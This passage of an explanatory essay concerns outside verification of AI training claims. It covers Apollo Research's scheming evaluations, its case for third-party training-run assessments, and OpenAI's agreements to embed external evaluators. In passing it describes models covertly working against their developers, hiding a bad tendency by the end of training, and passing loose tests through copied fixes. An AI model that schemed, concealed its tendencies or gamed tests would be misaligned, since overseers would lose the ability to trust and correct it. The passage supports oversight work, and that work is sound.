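| The gain carries over | Outside scores for the starting checkpoint as well as the final one |
| Passing tests is what users need | A sample of accepted patches from both checkpoints, reviewed blind by maintainers |

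The company already has the information for most of this, but the last two rows need new work. Four attempts at each of 500 outside tasks, for two checkpoints, would take 4,000 rollouts, about as many as 31 steps of the main Arctic-SWE run. For the review, METR's method of mixing in human patches is worth copying, because METR learned from them that the reviewers reject a third of good work.

### Outside access to training runs

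Readers would still have to trust the company's account. Outside evaluators could check it, but until recently they usually audited a model only after it was finished and shortly before its release, according to El Observador's *OpenAI suma evaluadores externos de seguridad para investigar la subversión de modelos*.

Apollo Research contributes to system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. It tests for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers. Apollo evaluated near-final checkpoints of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and GPT-5.4 in March. For GPT-5.5 in April, it compared a representative final checkpoint with earlier ones, and its work on GPT-5.6 Sol in July also included pre-release checkpoints. Apollo had access to a checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 but declined to give a formal assessment.

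In *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments*, Apollo argues that assessing a model only after training is too late, because the model might reveal a bad tendency midway through and learn to hide it by the end. The post proposes three kinds of assessment. Each would also help check a solve-rate curve, although that isn't its purpose.

In a checkpoint evaluation, outsiders test intermediate versions of the model. They can query the checkpoints directly, or send the developer a fixed set of tests to run and get the transcripts back. Either method would show whether a gain carries over to tasks that the developer didn't choose. In a data inspection, outsiders examine the training environments, rewards and rollouts, where they could find loose tests and copied fixes. In a process review, the developer gives outsiders a record of what it changed during the run and why, which would reveal restarts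 and changes of settings that aren't visible in a joined-up curve.

Developers have reason to resist sharing this information, because it is some of their most valuable. The post separates secrets that are valuable only in bulk, such as transcripts, from those that can be stated in a sentence, such as a detail of the algorithm. Outsiders can study the first kind on the developer's own computers, with limits on what they take away. For the second kind, developers have little protection beyond a confidentiality agreement. But the work can run alongside training, so it need not delay a release.

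OpenAI has now agreed to some of this. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that it signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November 2026. Six people from Apollo will work inside the company for four months. They will examine whether training rewarded subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has occurred in internal use, and whether it would be detectable in the models' reasoning. METR will carry out two assessments focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

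According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which cites TechCrunch, Apollo can query intermediate checkpoints and will get the results of reinforcement-learning runs, including rewards and any available reasoning traces. It will also see records of how OpenAI intervened in training. But the access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, and OpenAI chooses which employees may talk to Apollo. thezvi objects that this falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September.

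Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals limit what readers can judge. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

The first assessments cover alignment and safeguards, so nobody has been asked to verify a coding score. But Apollo will have rollouts, rewards, intervention records and working checkpoints from the same company, which is most of what an outsider would need to verify one.
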